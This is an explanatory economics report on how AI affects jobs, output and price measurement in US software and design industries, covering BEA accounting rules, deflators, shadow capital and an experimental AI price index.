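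Losing junior jobs has a limited effect on output because juniors earn less. If 5 percent of the industry's jobs disappear and each paid 60 percent of the industry's average pay, total pay falls by 3 percent. If clients' bills fall by the same amount, value added falls by about 2.6 percent, and the industry's share of GDP drops from 1.78 to about 1.74 percent.

### Could something other than AI explain the job losses?

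Several other changes that could have reduced employment happened at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. They would have reduced it at different times, and only some would also have reduced output.

Demand for online services jumped during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and technology companies hired as if demand would keep growing. In computer systems design, payroll rose by 14.7 percent in 2021 while value added rose by 10.8 percent. In 2023, payroll grew more slowly than value added. This looks like firms correcting earlier over-hiring, which probably explains a good part of the early job losses. It is a weaker explanation for the losses in late 2025 because they came four years after the hiring boom.

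The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. Higher rates make it harder for start-ups to raise money, and they discourage custom software projects because clients pay for them immediately and benefit over several years. But value added in computer systems design grew faster in 2023 than in 2022, so high rates did not stop clients from spending. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and the industry was still losing jobs a year and a half later.

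Until 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. From 2022, a 2017 tax law required them to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the US would have no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year because the five-year schedule starts halfway through the year. It would owe 21 percent tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000.

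The tax change took effect 11 months before ChatGPT came out, so its effects could easily be mistaken for those of AI. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. If the rule had been the main cause, hiring should have recovered, but the industry lost another 26,000 jobs by March 2026. The much slower losses in spring 2026 could be a delayed response to the new law.

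White-collar sectors outside software have also lost jobs. Sectors that produce more than 40 percent of US GDP have cut jobs over three years while their output kept growing, and the cuts began long before AI threatened widespread job losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Over-hiring and interest rates could have affected all these sectors, and so could AI, but only in the later years. Computer systems design has lost jobs faster than other exposed sectors, so its losses probably have additional causes, such as the tax rule or the sector's unusually heavy use of AI.

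When an American IT firm moves programming to India, it employs fewer people in the United States but can still bill its clients the same amount. Its revenue then stays the same, while its value added falls by what it pays the developers abroad. The change in tax rules discouraged offshoring by making companies spread the deduction for foreign development over 15 years, but lower wages still make offshoring cheaper for many projects.

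Offshoring is especially hard to distinguish from AI in an IT firm's accounts. Suppose one firm dismisses a developer in Ohio who earned $120,000 and pays a contractor in Bangalore $40,000 for the same work. Another firm dismisses a developer on the same salary and spends $40,000 on AI services. If both firms bill their clients the same amount as before, each reports $120,000 less in pay, $40,000 more in purchases and $40,000 less in value added. Statisticians can tell the two cases apart only if they know what each firm bought and from whom.

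## How do the national accounts record work that moves to an AI tool?

When a client replaces a designer or developer with an AI tool, GDP can fall, rise or stay the same. The effect depends on whether the client is a business or a household, whether BEA counts the purchase as investment, and which country the supplier works in.

### Four clients who stop hiring

In each of these examples, a client stops paying $1,000 for a piece of work. The business clients buy a $30 AI subscription instead, and their own sales stay the same. For simplicity, the designer or developer buys nothing from other businesses, so the whole $1,000 is value added.

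The first client is a restaurant that used to buy its logo from an American freelancer for $1,000. It has sales of $400,000 and buys $150,000 of food, rent and other inputs, including the logo, so its value added is $250,000. When it uses a $30 AI tool instead, its purchases fall to $149,030 and its value added rises to $250,970. The design sector loses $1,000 of value added, the restaurant gains $970 as surplus, and the AI vendor and its suppliers gain $30. GDP doesn't change, because diners bought the same meals at the same prices.

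BEA does not treat the logo as an investment, even though the restaurant may use it for 20 years. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of BEA's methods handbook, limits investment in artistic works to originals that a business copies for the public, such as films, books and greeting-card designs.

The second client is a restaurant that used to pay an American developer $1,000 for a small booking program. Custom software does count as investment, so BEA didn't subtract the $1,000 from the restaurant's sales when calculating its value added. If the restaurant now builds the program with a $30 AI subscription, the developer's value added falls by $1,000. The AI vendor's value added rises by $30, but the restaurant's falls by $30 because the subscription is an intermediate input. GDP therefore falls by the full $1,000, although the restaurant still has a booking program.

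The fall is smaller if BEA records the restaurant's work as own-account software, meaning software an organisation makes for its own use. If an employee spends $200 worth of time on the program, its recorded value is $230, including the subscription, and GDP falls by $770. The fall is also smaller, at $970, if BEA instead treats the subscription itself as a software purchase. That could happen because the handbook counts all software purchases as investment, even when the buyer's books treat them as an ordinary expense. The treatment depends on whether the AI vendor's receipts reach BEA as sales of software or of a computing service.

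The third client is a couple who used to pay an interior designer $1,000 to plan their living room. They now do it with a free chatbot. Consumer spending falls by $1,000 and so does GDP, because unpaid work at home doesn't count. The chatbot adds nothing either. If answering the couple uses 10 cents of electricity, the power company and its suppliers gain 10 cents of value added and the AI vendor loses 10 cents. (The couple will probably spend the $1,000 on something else, which would restore GDP but not the designer's income.)

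The fourth client is a restaurant that used to pay an illustrator in Manila $1,000. That payment was for an import, so it was never part of US output. After the switch, the restaurant gains $970 and the AI vendor gains $30, which raises US GDP by $1,000 without any loss to American designers. If the restaurant had been buying custom software from Manila instead, GDP would not change, because the fall in investment would offset the fall in imports.

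| Client and former supplier | Supplier's US industry | Client's industry | AI vendor and its suppliers | US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, American designer | −$1,000 | +$970 | +$30 | No change |
| Restaurant, American developer | −$1,000 | −$30 | +$30 | −$1,000 |
| Household, American designer | −$1,000 | No change | No change | −$1,000 |
| Restaurant, illustrator in Manila | No change | +$970 | +$30 | +$1,000 |

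Computer systems design's share of GDP depends far more on the change in its own value added (the first column) than on the change in GDP (the last column). If the industry lost $26 billion of value added, a twentieth of its 2024 total, its share would drop from 1.78 to about 1.69 percent. A matching $26 billion fall in GDP would change that figure by less than 0.002 percentage points, because the industry is a small part of the economy.

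GDP is more exposed to the second case than to the others. Custom software investment was about $261 billion in 2024, calculated by multiplying the volume in BEA's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) by the matching index in BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). If clients replaced a tenth of it with AI subscriptions and BEA recorded none of the work the clients did themselves, GDP would be up to $26 billion, or 0.09 percent, lower. That is too little to notice in a year's growth, but it would be a large loss for the firms that write the software.

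### Software that a company writes for itself

Nobody buys the software that a bank's programmers write for the bank, so it has no price. BEA values it by adding up what it cost to make: the pay of the people who wrote it, the goods and services they used up, and a charge for the use of equipment.

BEA estimates the value of software that companies write for themselves from wages, rather than by asking them how much they wrote. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in an industry by their average wage, then halves the result because it assumes they spend half their time on new or improved software. If a bank pays ten programmers $150,000 each a year, BEA would record about $750,000 of investment, plus the other costs of writing the software.

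If AI lets five programmers do the same work and the bank dismisses the other five, recorded investment falls to $375,000. The bank has just as much new software as before and its payroll is $750,000 lower, but its measured value added falls by $375,000. If the bank keeps all ten and they write twice as much, recorded investment stays at $750,000. In current prices, faster programming can lower recorded investment or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it unless pay rises or the bank buys more inputs. Even a large AI bill could take years to show up in the accounts, because BEA estimates purchased inputs as a ratio to pay, mainly using the Economic Census, which takes place every five years.

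The national accounts count own-account software as output of the industry that makes it, so they record the loss in this example in banking, not in the software sector. If the bank instead moves work from an outside contractor to its own staff, computer systems design loses the contractor's whole fee, while banking gains only what the work costs the bank.

Many people who now write software with AI are not programmers. A marketing assistant who builds an order-tracking tool is in neither of the occupations BEA counts, so BEA does not record the tool as investment. The restaurant's booking program would probably go unrecorded for the same reason, so the full $1,000 fall in GDP is more realistic than the $770 one.

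Data on programmers' wages arrive too slowly for BEA's quarterly estimates of in-house software, so BEA extends the latest annual estimate using employment in four industries: computer systems design, software publishing, data processing and hosting, and computer manufacturing. When IT contractors lay people off because their clients have taken programming in-house, this method lowers the estimate even though in-house software is growing. The annual figures, which use the wage data, would correct the error later. BEA may have changed the method since the 2019 handbook.

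The annual figures show no drop so far. Own-account software investment rose almost 16 percent, from $84.3 billion in 2022 to $97.4 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025). GDP rose about 12 percent over the same period. Companies were spending more on programmers' time, but these figures don't show how much more software they got for it.

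Valuing assets at cost works worst when the cost is close to zero. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that AI can now generate software, design assets and films with little human work. A business might use such an asset for years, but its value at cost would be almost nothing. Market prices don't help much either, because it is hard to define one unit of a song or a design.

BEA estimates the value of greeting-card designs from the revenue they are expected to earn, not from what they cost to produce. It attributes 15 percent of revenue in that category to new artwork. If a card company replaced all its illustrators with an image generator and its cards sold as well as before, recorded investment in designs would therefore not change. Recorded software investment would fall sharply if a bank replaced its programmers in the same way, because BEA values in-house software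 by its production costs.

### Renting AI instead of owning it

Two clinics that treat the same patients with the same technology can have different value added, depending on whether they buy or rent the technology. If a clinic buys a server and a program, BEA counts the purchase as investment and doesn't subtract it from the clinic's output. If the clinic rents the same computing power from a cloud company, BEA counts the rent as an intermediate input and subtracts it. Rent of $1,200 a year therefore lowers the clinic's value added by $1,200 a year and raises the cloud company's by the same amount, less what the cloud company spends on its own inputs.

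Bontadini and colleagues argue that this makes AI look less widespread than it is. Most businesses rent AI by the month or pay for each request, so the servers and models they depend on appear only in their suppliers' accounts. The draft treats the rent as the yearly cost of "shadow capital", equipment and software that the client uses but doesn't own:

payment for AI services = yearly cost of using one unit of AI capital × units of shadow capital

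One correction adds a client's payment for rented AI back to the client's income from capital. Suppose a consultancy pays $1 million in wages, earns $50,000 from AI software that it owns, and spends $100,000 a year on rented AI. In official figures, its income from AI capital is 5 percent of its wages. With the rent added back, it is 15 percent. The same $100,000 must be subtracted from the AI vendor's capital income, so the two corrections roughly cancel in the national total. They cancel less closely if the vendor has enough market power to charge more than its capital costs.

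The draft's elasticity estimates for software are probably too low because they rely on statistics that cover only the AI businesses own. When the price of AI falls and businesses rent a lot more of it, those statistics show hardly any response.

When a firm uses rented computing to build something that lasts, such as a version of a language model trained on its own documents, Bontadini and colleagues would count the spending as part of the cost of own-account software rather than as shadow capital. Existing rules already allow this, but it is hard to do in practice because the cloud company sends the same kind of invoice whether or not the firm is building something that lasts.

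Renting shifts value added between industries for other products too. When a bakery sells its vans and leases replacements, the leasing industry gains value added, because the national accounts ordinarily record the return on an asset in its owner's industry. This makes the software sector's share harder to interpret. If thousands of clinics replace programs they own with subscriptions, value added moves from health care to the companies selling the subscriptions, even if no additional software is written.

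Rented AI probably had little effect on industries' shares of output in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, developer tools and AI cloud computing at about $72 billion that year. Even if American businesses had paid all of it, the total would have been less than a quarter of one percent of US GDP. The draft's base case for 2035 is about $1.9 trillion, at which point the way the accounts record rented AI would affect the shares of whole industries.

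### Which industry do AI companies belong to?

The $30 that the restaurant pays for its AI subscription may count toward the software sector's output. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who all work at BEA, write in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that three broad industries matter most for AI production: manufacturing, which includes chips; information, which includes software publishing; and professional and business services, which includes research and computer services.

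Because each workplace has its own industry code, one AI company can be spread over several industries. An office that develops a chatbot and sells subscriptions to it probably counts as software publishing, and a data centre that runs the chatbot probably counts as data processing and hosting. A laboratory that mainly does research could fall under scientific research and development, and a firm that installs chatbots for clients falls under computer systems design. The statistical agencies don't publish the codes of individual companies, so outsiders have to guess how a particular company is classified.

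The guess about how to classify AI vendors can reverse the answer to the main question. Software publishing produced about $330 billion of value added in 2023. Suppose its older firms lose a tenth of that, or $33 billion, to clients who build their own tools with AI, while AI vendors in the same industry add $60 billion. The industry grows by 8 percent, so its share of GDP rises if GDP grows by 5 percent. If BEA places the AI vendors in data processing instead, software publishing's share falls by about 14 percent, even though the older firms lose the same amount.

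AI companies can also add to their industry's output before they have many customers. BEA counts new product development as investment in research and development, and values it at cost. If a laboratory pays its researchers $1 million and a cloud company $3 million to train a model, BEA would record at least $4 million of research output. The laboratory's value added would rise by at least $1 million, even if the model never earned any revenue. BEA would not record similar output for a design studio that spends a month trying out ideas for a client.

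*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how large the AI industry would be if it had its own line in the national accounts. It treats American AI as an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. By its count, the island's GDP was $42 billion in 2023, $102 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 0.8 percent of US GDP, more than two-thirds of software publishing's share in 2023.

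It would be a mistake to add that $251 billion to the software sector's output or to assume it is already included. Korinek and McKelvey started from electricity use, not companies' sales. They used it to estimate how much computing American data centres did, priced that computing at what it would cost to rent, and assumed that half went to training models and half to answering requests. They also assumed that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing, which gives $164 billion of revenue for 2025. That is more than twice the worldwide revenue in Bontadini and colleagues' draft. One likely reason is that the computing total includes free chatbots and AI companies' own use, neither of which brings in revenue directly.

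### Is a large amount of AI output going uncounted?

*AI Dark Output*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, warns that most of what AI produces could become invisible in official statistics. It gives the example of a company that stops buying a $10,000 personnel service and does the work itself with $10 of AI, and concludes that GDP falls by $9,990.

That conclusion is wrong if the company's sales don't fall. As with the restaurant's logo, the company's purchases fall by $9,990, its value added rises by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change. The personnel firm's lost output becomes surplus in the company's industry. SemiAnalysis similarly expects hospitals that use AI for paperwork to look stagnant while AI vendors get the credit. But a private hospital's value added also rises if it spends less on paperwork and charges patients the same.

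If competition forces the company to pass the saving on to its customers, GDP in current prices falls by up to $9,990, at least until customers spend the money elsewhere. The volume of output need not fall if statisticians notice the lower prices.

SemiAnalysis has a much better case when the client is a household, a buyer of custom software or a government. The examples above cover the first two. The case is better for government because statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide. If a city council replaces a $10,000 service with $10 of AI, its measured output falls by $9,990 even if residents notice no difference. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to cause serious underestimates of output in education, welfare administration and policing for this reason. They also warn that measured output could fall while people become better off, for instance if a chatbot gives accurate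 medical advice that used to require a paid appointment.

Free tools are the clearest case of value that GDP leaves out. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, so roughly 4 percent of users paid for it. They list three ways to value free use: the cost of serving those users, the price of the paid version, or the amount of money people say they would need to give the tool up. The three could give very different answers, and the last measures how much people benefit, which GDP has never been meant to include for any product.

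SemiAnalysis also includes work that nobody would have paid for before, such as a quick background report before a meeting. If the report helps to win a contract, its value appears in the company's sales. If it changes nothing, it is hard to see what output is missing from the statistics. The article's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the yearly cost of labour in tasks that AI could plausibly take over or speed up, and SemiAnalysis says to read it as "exposed labor, not missing output".

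Korinek and McKelvey report much larger numbers. Adjusted for the falling price of a given quality of AI, their measure of AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. If all of that improvement had reached final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that the error in today's GDP is large enough to matter. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and businesses that use a higher-scoring model don't necessarily produce proportionally more.

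Even if the upper bound were correct, we could infer little from it about the software sector's share of output, because the missing growth is in volumes and the share is measured in current prices. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI to computer chips. The quantity and quality of chips grew enormously for decades, but the industry's share of GDP stayed modest because each generation was so much cheaper than the last.

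A different undercount could slightly affect software and design's share of GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argues that US GDP leaves out most of the value added by the chip designer Nvidia because of how the accounts handle its international supply chain. If that is right, GDP is higher than published and every other industry's share is a little lower. Correcting the figure would not change whether American designers and developers have lost work.

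### What statisticians plan to change

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, covers AI directly. A resolution of the United Nations (2025) recommends that countries use this edition when they report internationally comparable figures, but the US accounts still follow the 2008 edition. A late draft of one chapter of the 2025 edition, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report investment in them as a separate item within the software total.

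That item would cover AI systems that businesses own but not the restaurant's $30, because the draft treats cloud services mainly as intermediate inputs. The draft makes exceptions for longer commitments. A software licence counts as the customer's asset if it lasts more than a year, or if it lasts one year and renews automatically. A company counts as the owner of a cloud server if it has the server to itself on a long contract and bears the risk of operating it. Bontadini and colleagues object that these exceptions leave out pay-per-use AI, the fastest-growing part.

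The exceptions could also make GDP depend on how a tool is licensed. Suppose two restaurants use the same AI design tool, one on a monthly plan and the other on an annual licence that renews automatically. The national accounts would count the first restaurant's payments as an expense and the second's as investment. If the vendor persuaded all its customers to switch to the annual licence, recorded investment and GDP would rise even if customers used the tool in the same way.

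Highfill and colleagues describe a more useful addition for the software sector, an AI satellite account. A satellite account is a separate set of tables that measures one activity across all industries, using the same methods as GDP. BEA already has one for the digital economy, which it put at 10 percent of GDP in 2022. To build one for AI, BEA would identify the relevant products in its detailed tables of what each industry makes and buys, estimate how much of each product is AI, and calculate the associated value added and jobs. An analyst could then subtract the AI part from software publishing and see whether the rest of the industry was shrinking.

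BEA has not produced an estimate. It would first have to define AI production, including whether building data centres is part of it. Identifying that production in the tables would be even harder, because none of the thousands of products listed consists only of AI. The tables distinguish three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking but have a single entry for engineering services. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with company reports, commercial data and counts of workers in occupations such as data scientist. Changing the government's surveys would take many years. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, where Korinek is a fellow, wants statistical agencies to start on satellite accounts now (PIIE, 2026).

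A satellite account would measure what AI companies produce, but it would not show whose work their products replaced. To find that out, statisticians need to know what clients buy. Coyle and Poquiz propose that statistical agencies start collecting data on the AI services that firms purchase. In two British surveys, about a fifth of firms said they were using or testing AI, but surveys of this kind rarely cover what the firms bought or how much they spent. Those that do cover spending tend to group AI with other software.

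Purchase data would miss AI that comes inside products firms already pay for, such as Microsoft 365 and Adobe's programs. A studio's software bill might stay the same while its designers start generating half their images. Coyle and Poquiz therefore also want labour surveys to record which tasks people do, how long they take and what technology people use. They compare the problem to the arrival of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but somebody had to count the factories to show that work had moved there from cottages.

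## Can official statistics tell less work from cheaper work?

When an industry's sales fall, its clients may be ordering less work or paying less for each job. Statisticians separate the two by dividing sales by a price index, called a deflator, and an error in the index can make growth look like decline. Suppose design studios' sales fall from $100 million to $90 million in a year while the price of a design falls by 40 percent. At the first year's prices, the second year's work is worth $90 million ÷ 0.6, or $150 million, so clients got 50 percent more design. If the official price index wrongly shows a 3 percent rise, the same calculation gives $90 million ÷ 1.03, or about $87 million, a 13 percent fall.

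The sector's share of output is the same in the true and official figures, because it is calculated at current prices. A wrong deflator therefore can't hide a falling share, but it can hide the reason. If nothing else affected demand, the true figures imply a price elasticity of about 0.8, so cheaper design lowers the sector's share. The official figures show a 3 percent price rise and a 13 percent drop in volume, which implies an elasticity above 4. Anyone relying on them would expect cheaper design to raise the share.

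Official statistics would mismeasure productivity in the same way. If designers' hours fell by 10 percent, true output per hour would rise by 67 percent, but the official figures would show a 3 percent fall.

### How BEA prices software

BEA uses different price indexes for packaged software, which a publisher sells to many customers, and for custom software. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) describes both, though BEA may have changed some details since.

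The index for packaged software starts from a producer price index, which BLS compiles from the prices that software publishers charge. Fleming (2024) explains in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* that when a new version is better than the old one, BLS asks the publisher what the improvements cost to develop and divides that cost by the number of licences sold. Suppose a new version costs $110 instead of $100, and the publisher spent $500,000 on new features and sold 100,000 licences. BLS would value the improvements at $5 a licence and record a 5 percent price increase instead of 10 percent.

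AI could make this adjustment too small. If AI cuts the cost of developing the same features to $100,000, they count for only $1 a licence and the recorded price increase is 9 percent, although customers get the same program. BEA takes a further 3.2 percentage points a year off the index, based on past differences between BLS's indexes and ones that adjust more fully for quality. That correction would offset the error caused by AI only if the two happened to match.

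Custom software has no standard product to follow from one year to the next, so BEA estimates its price mostly from the cost of making it. The price index is a weighted average of the packaged software index and an index of programmers' wages and other input costs. BEA gave costs a weight of 75 percent when it introduced the average in 2003, according to Strassner and Wasshausen (2021) in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*. Since 2018 BEA has also reduced the growth of the cost index to allow for rising productivity. The reduction averaged about 0.8 percentage points a year from 2007.

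Suppose wages and other costs rise by 4 percent in a year and packaged software gets 3 percent cheaper. With the 2003 weights, BEA's price index for custom software rises by 0.75 × (4 − 0.8) − 0.25 × 3, or about 1.7 percent, where 0.8 is the productivity adjustment. Now suppose AI also lets developers write the same program in two-thirds of the time. Even after the pay rise, the labour in the program costs 31 percent less than before, but the index still rises by about 1.7 percent unless BEA enlarges the adjustment. BEA bases the adjustment mainly on productivity in private business as a whole, which faster programming would barely change.

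Laying off junior developers can also raise the measured price of software, even if clients are paying less for each program. This happens when the price index uses wage data that don't hold experience constant, because the layoffs raise the average wage.

### The trouble with using wages as prices

The economist Dale Jorgenson objected to wage-based software prices in 2001. He argued that BEA's indexes for custom and own-account software were distorted because they did not adjust for programmers becoming more productive, according to *Information Processing Equipment and Software in the National Accounts* (Grimm, Moulton and Wasshausen, 2002).

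The distortion is easiest to see in own-account software, which BEA values at cost. Suppose a bank's programmers spend 10,000 hours on new software and earn $75 an hour. Leaving out other costs, the software is worth $750,000. If the deflator is simply the hourly wage, then

volume = (hours × wage) ÷ wage = hours

The measured volume of software then depends only on the hours people spent writing it. If programmers produced twice as much in the same time, the measured volume would not change, and a bank that used AI to produce the same software in half the hours would appear to have produced half as much.

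BEA responded in 2003 by adding the packaged software index to the average, and in 2018 by introducing the productivity adjustment. The adjustment lowered the estimated average growth of custom and own-account software prices between 1997 and 2017 from 1.0 percent to −0.1 percent a year. Strassner and Wasshausen, both of BEA, call it imprecise and conservative. BEA deflates own-account software with the custom software index, so an error in that index also affects the own-account figures.

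BEA also tried to measure the price of software relative to how much it does. It used a database of more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013, with each project's price and number of function points, a standard industry measure of how much a program does for its users. Early results showed prices falling by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would add up to a fall of 52 to 87 percent over seven years. The published index rose by about 1 percent a year.

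The price of a function point varied a lot between projects, which suggested that function points were not all alike and that a program with more of them was not necessarily better. BEA tested dozens of statistical models but dropped the new index because it was too volatile. Its researchers therefore had evidence that custom software was getting much cheaper well before generative AI, but no reliable estimate of how much.

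Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM whose study BEA funded, later estimated that software prices fell by 6.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0 percent in the official figures. Over six years, those rates add up to falls of 33 percent and 11 percent. He treated a company's whole IT department as the producer, combined the prices of everything it uses, including developers, cloud computing and open-source software, and then adjusted for productivity. His estimate ends before ChatGPT's release, and it includes savings from cheaper computing as well as from faster programming, so it doesn't directly measure what a client pays an outside developer.

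BEA's 2026 update did little to address this problem. In its preview, BEA announced a new deflator for the software that consumers buy, which combines consumer prices with producer prices for games and hosting services, but listed no change to the deflators for custom or own-account software.

### What price fall do the industry's figures imply?

An industry's price index is its value added in current prices divided by its volume. The table shows this index for computer systems design, using volumes from FRED. The index equals 1 in 2017.

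| Year | Value added ($ billion) | Volume (billion 2017 dollars) | Implied price index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 393.5 | 437.9 | 0.899 | |
| 2021 | 436.1 | 513.4 | 0.849 | −5.5% |
| 2022 | 460.6 | 564.4 | 0.816 | −3.9% |
| 2023 | 492.5 | 604.4 | 0.815 | −0.2% |
| 2024 | 522.2 | 648.2 | 0.806 | −1.1% |

The implied price fell by 9 percent in the two years before 2022, but by only 1.3 percent in the two years after, just as developers started using AI to write code.

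The published software indexes show the same slowdown. In BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* series for all software, prices fell by 10.9 percent from 2017 to 2022 and by 1.2 percent from 2022 to 2025. BEA's index for custom software fell by 0.6 percent between 2022 and 2024, and its index for own-account software rose by 0.2 percent in 2023.

The implied index measures the price of value added, which can move differently from the fees clients pay. Suppose an IT firm bills $100 for a job and buys $30 of inputs, so its value added is $70. If the fee for the same job falls to $90 and the same inputs rise to $31.50, value added falls to $58.50. The fee falls by 10 percent, but the price of value added falls by 16 percent. If inputs are 30 percent of the industry's sales and their prices rose by 5 percent between 2022 and 2024, a 1.3 percent fall in the price of value added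 would mean that fees rose slightly.

Fees may really have changed so little. Coding is only part of a software project, and AI agents that write whole programs came into wide use only after 2024. If coding is 40 percent of a project's cost and AI cut coding time by a quarter, the project would cost 10 percent less. A 9 percent rise in wages and other costs over the same two years would cancel nearly all of that saving. Firms may also have kept some of the savings as profit.

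But the official figures are weak evidence for this, because they would look much the same if AI had made programming far cheaper. The productivity adjustment lowers the custom software index by only about 1.2 percent over two years, however much time AI saves. That index and the implied index slowed together, so BEA probably uses the custom software index to price a large part of the industry's output.

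The next table shows how much the industry's output would have grown in volume between 2022 and 2024 under different price assumptions. Every case uses the same 13.4 percent growth in value added at current prices.

| Assumed price change, 2022–2024 | Growth in volume |
|---|---|
| Up 6%, roughly like prices in the whole economy | 7% |
| Down 1.3%, the official figure | 15% |
| Down 12%, if Fleming's 6.4% a year had continued | 29% |
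| Down 30% | 62% |

In all four rows, the industry's share of GDP stays at about 1.8 percent, but the growth rates would lead to very different conclusions about productivity and about why the share stayed flat. In the first row, there would be no relative price cut. In the last row, clients would have responded to a steep price cut by buying enough extra software to keep the share from falling.

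### Which prices exist for design?

Design has much less price data than software. Official statistics have no annual line for specialized design, so nobody can calculate its implied price index as in the table above. An index for the wider group that contains it would mostly reflect the prices of other services.

BEA does price a few products that contain design work. It deflates investment in greeting-card designs with the producer price index for greeting-card publishers, and investment in stock photographs with the consumer price index for photo studios. Strassner and Wasshausen list industrial process design as a component of communications equipment, which BEA deflates with the price of engineering services.

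None of these measures the fee for a commissioned design. The greeting-card index tracks the price of finished cards, so it doesn't show a fall in the cost of artwork unless publishers also cut their prices. Photo studios mostly sell portraits and event photography, and their prices could easily rise while stock-photo companies cut theirs to compete with AI images.

The best evidence that logos and other graphic design are getting cheaper is still anecdotal, such as the Bangladeshi designer's account of $5 logos. Hourly rates on freelance platforms are better recorded, but they can stay the same even as the price of each design falls.

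### An experimental price index for AI

If official software prices miss the effect of AI, researchers can try measuring the price of AI itself. Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental index from the prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. The index averages the price of a million tokens of input and the price of a million tokens of output. That average starts at $45, for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023.

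By March 2026, a typical leading model cost $21 by this measure. The fitted trend falls 24.5 percent a year, but prices fluctuated so much that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 46 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The draft then divides each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The adjusted price falls 38.5 percent a year, with an interval from a 56 percent fall to a 14 percent fall.

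The adjustment seems too large for the scores it uses. On the capabilities scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best scores rose by 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterwards. At those rates, scores rose by about a third in three years. That would lower the $21 price to about $16, but the draft gives about $8.

Dividing by the score is questionable anyway, because the scale, like Celsius, has no natural zero, and a price index shouldn't depend on where the scale starts. Going from 130 to 150 is an increase of 15 percent, but if every score were 100 points lower, the same improvement would go from 30 to 50, an increase of 67 percent.

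With only three years of data, the choice and weighting of models can also change the result noticeably. The trend leaves out DeepSeek's R1, which cost $1.37 by the same measure, and an expensive version of GPT-5.2, which cost $94.50. It also gives less weight to six models that launched at high prices. The draft presents the index as a proof of concept.

Even a perfect version would measure the price of an input to design and software. If AI services are 3 percent of a studio's costs, a 38.5 percent fall in their price lowers those costs by only about 1 percent. The larger saving comes from needing fewer hours of designers' work, which the token price doesn't include. The cost of a job can also rise while tokens get cheaper if newer models use many more tokens to do it.

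Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI applications, models, tools and cloud services made up only 6 percent of worldwide software revenue in 2025. If AI had that weight in an overall software price index, a 38.5 percent fall in AI prices would lower the index by about 2.3 percent a year, which is more than the official index fell in 2025.

For AI agents built into business software, the draft suggests measuring the price of a completed task. Salesforce, for example, charges for its customer-service agent by the conversation. A completed task is closer than a million tokens to what a client used to buy from a freelancer or an IT firm. But statisticians would still need to know how many tasks the agent finishes without human help, because a low price doesn't make an agent good value if it fails half the time.

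### Are prices rising more slowly where firms use AI?

In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) studied 61 private industries, comparing the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest. Prices in the heavy-use industries rose by an average of 2.3 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 5.6 percent in the others. After allowing for earlier trends, they estimate that prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in the heavy-use industries. Wages and materials also added less to those industries' prices.

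They don't claim that AI caused the difference, and the timing makes AI unlikely to be the whole explanation. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so almost half the period came before it. Prices of energy and many goods rose unusually fast in 2022, mostly in industries that use little AI. A difference-in-differences comparison cannot separate the effect of such a shock from the effect of AI when both differ between the same groups of industries.

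The study is even less informative about software. Highfill and Samuels measured AI use in 19 broad sectors, so computer systems design gets the same score as law firms and accountants. Where BEA calculates software prices from wages and an assumed rate of productivity growth, those prices don't reflect any gains from AI beyond the assumed rate. Highfill and Samuels end by calling for data on how much each industry spends on AI and for price indexes that hold the quality of AI constant.

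### Counting code instead

Counting the work directly would avoid the need for a deflator. Software seems well suited to this because developers record every change they make. The number of changes has risen sharply at some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

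But a developer who has to submit twice as many changes can split each one in two. A change can also be useless but harmless, so nobody bothers to reverse it. The result shows that developers submitted more code, but not that the firm's customers got twice as much software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If coding activity rose by the full 180 percent, each release took more than twice as much of it as before.

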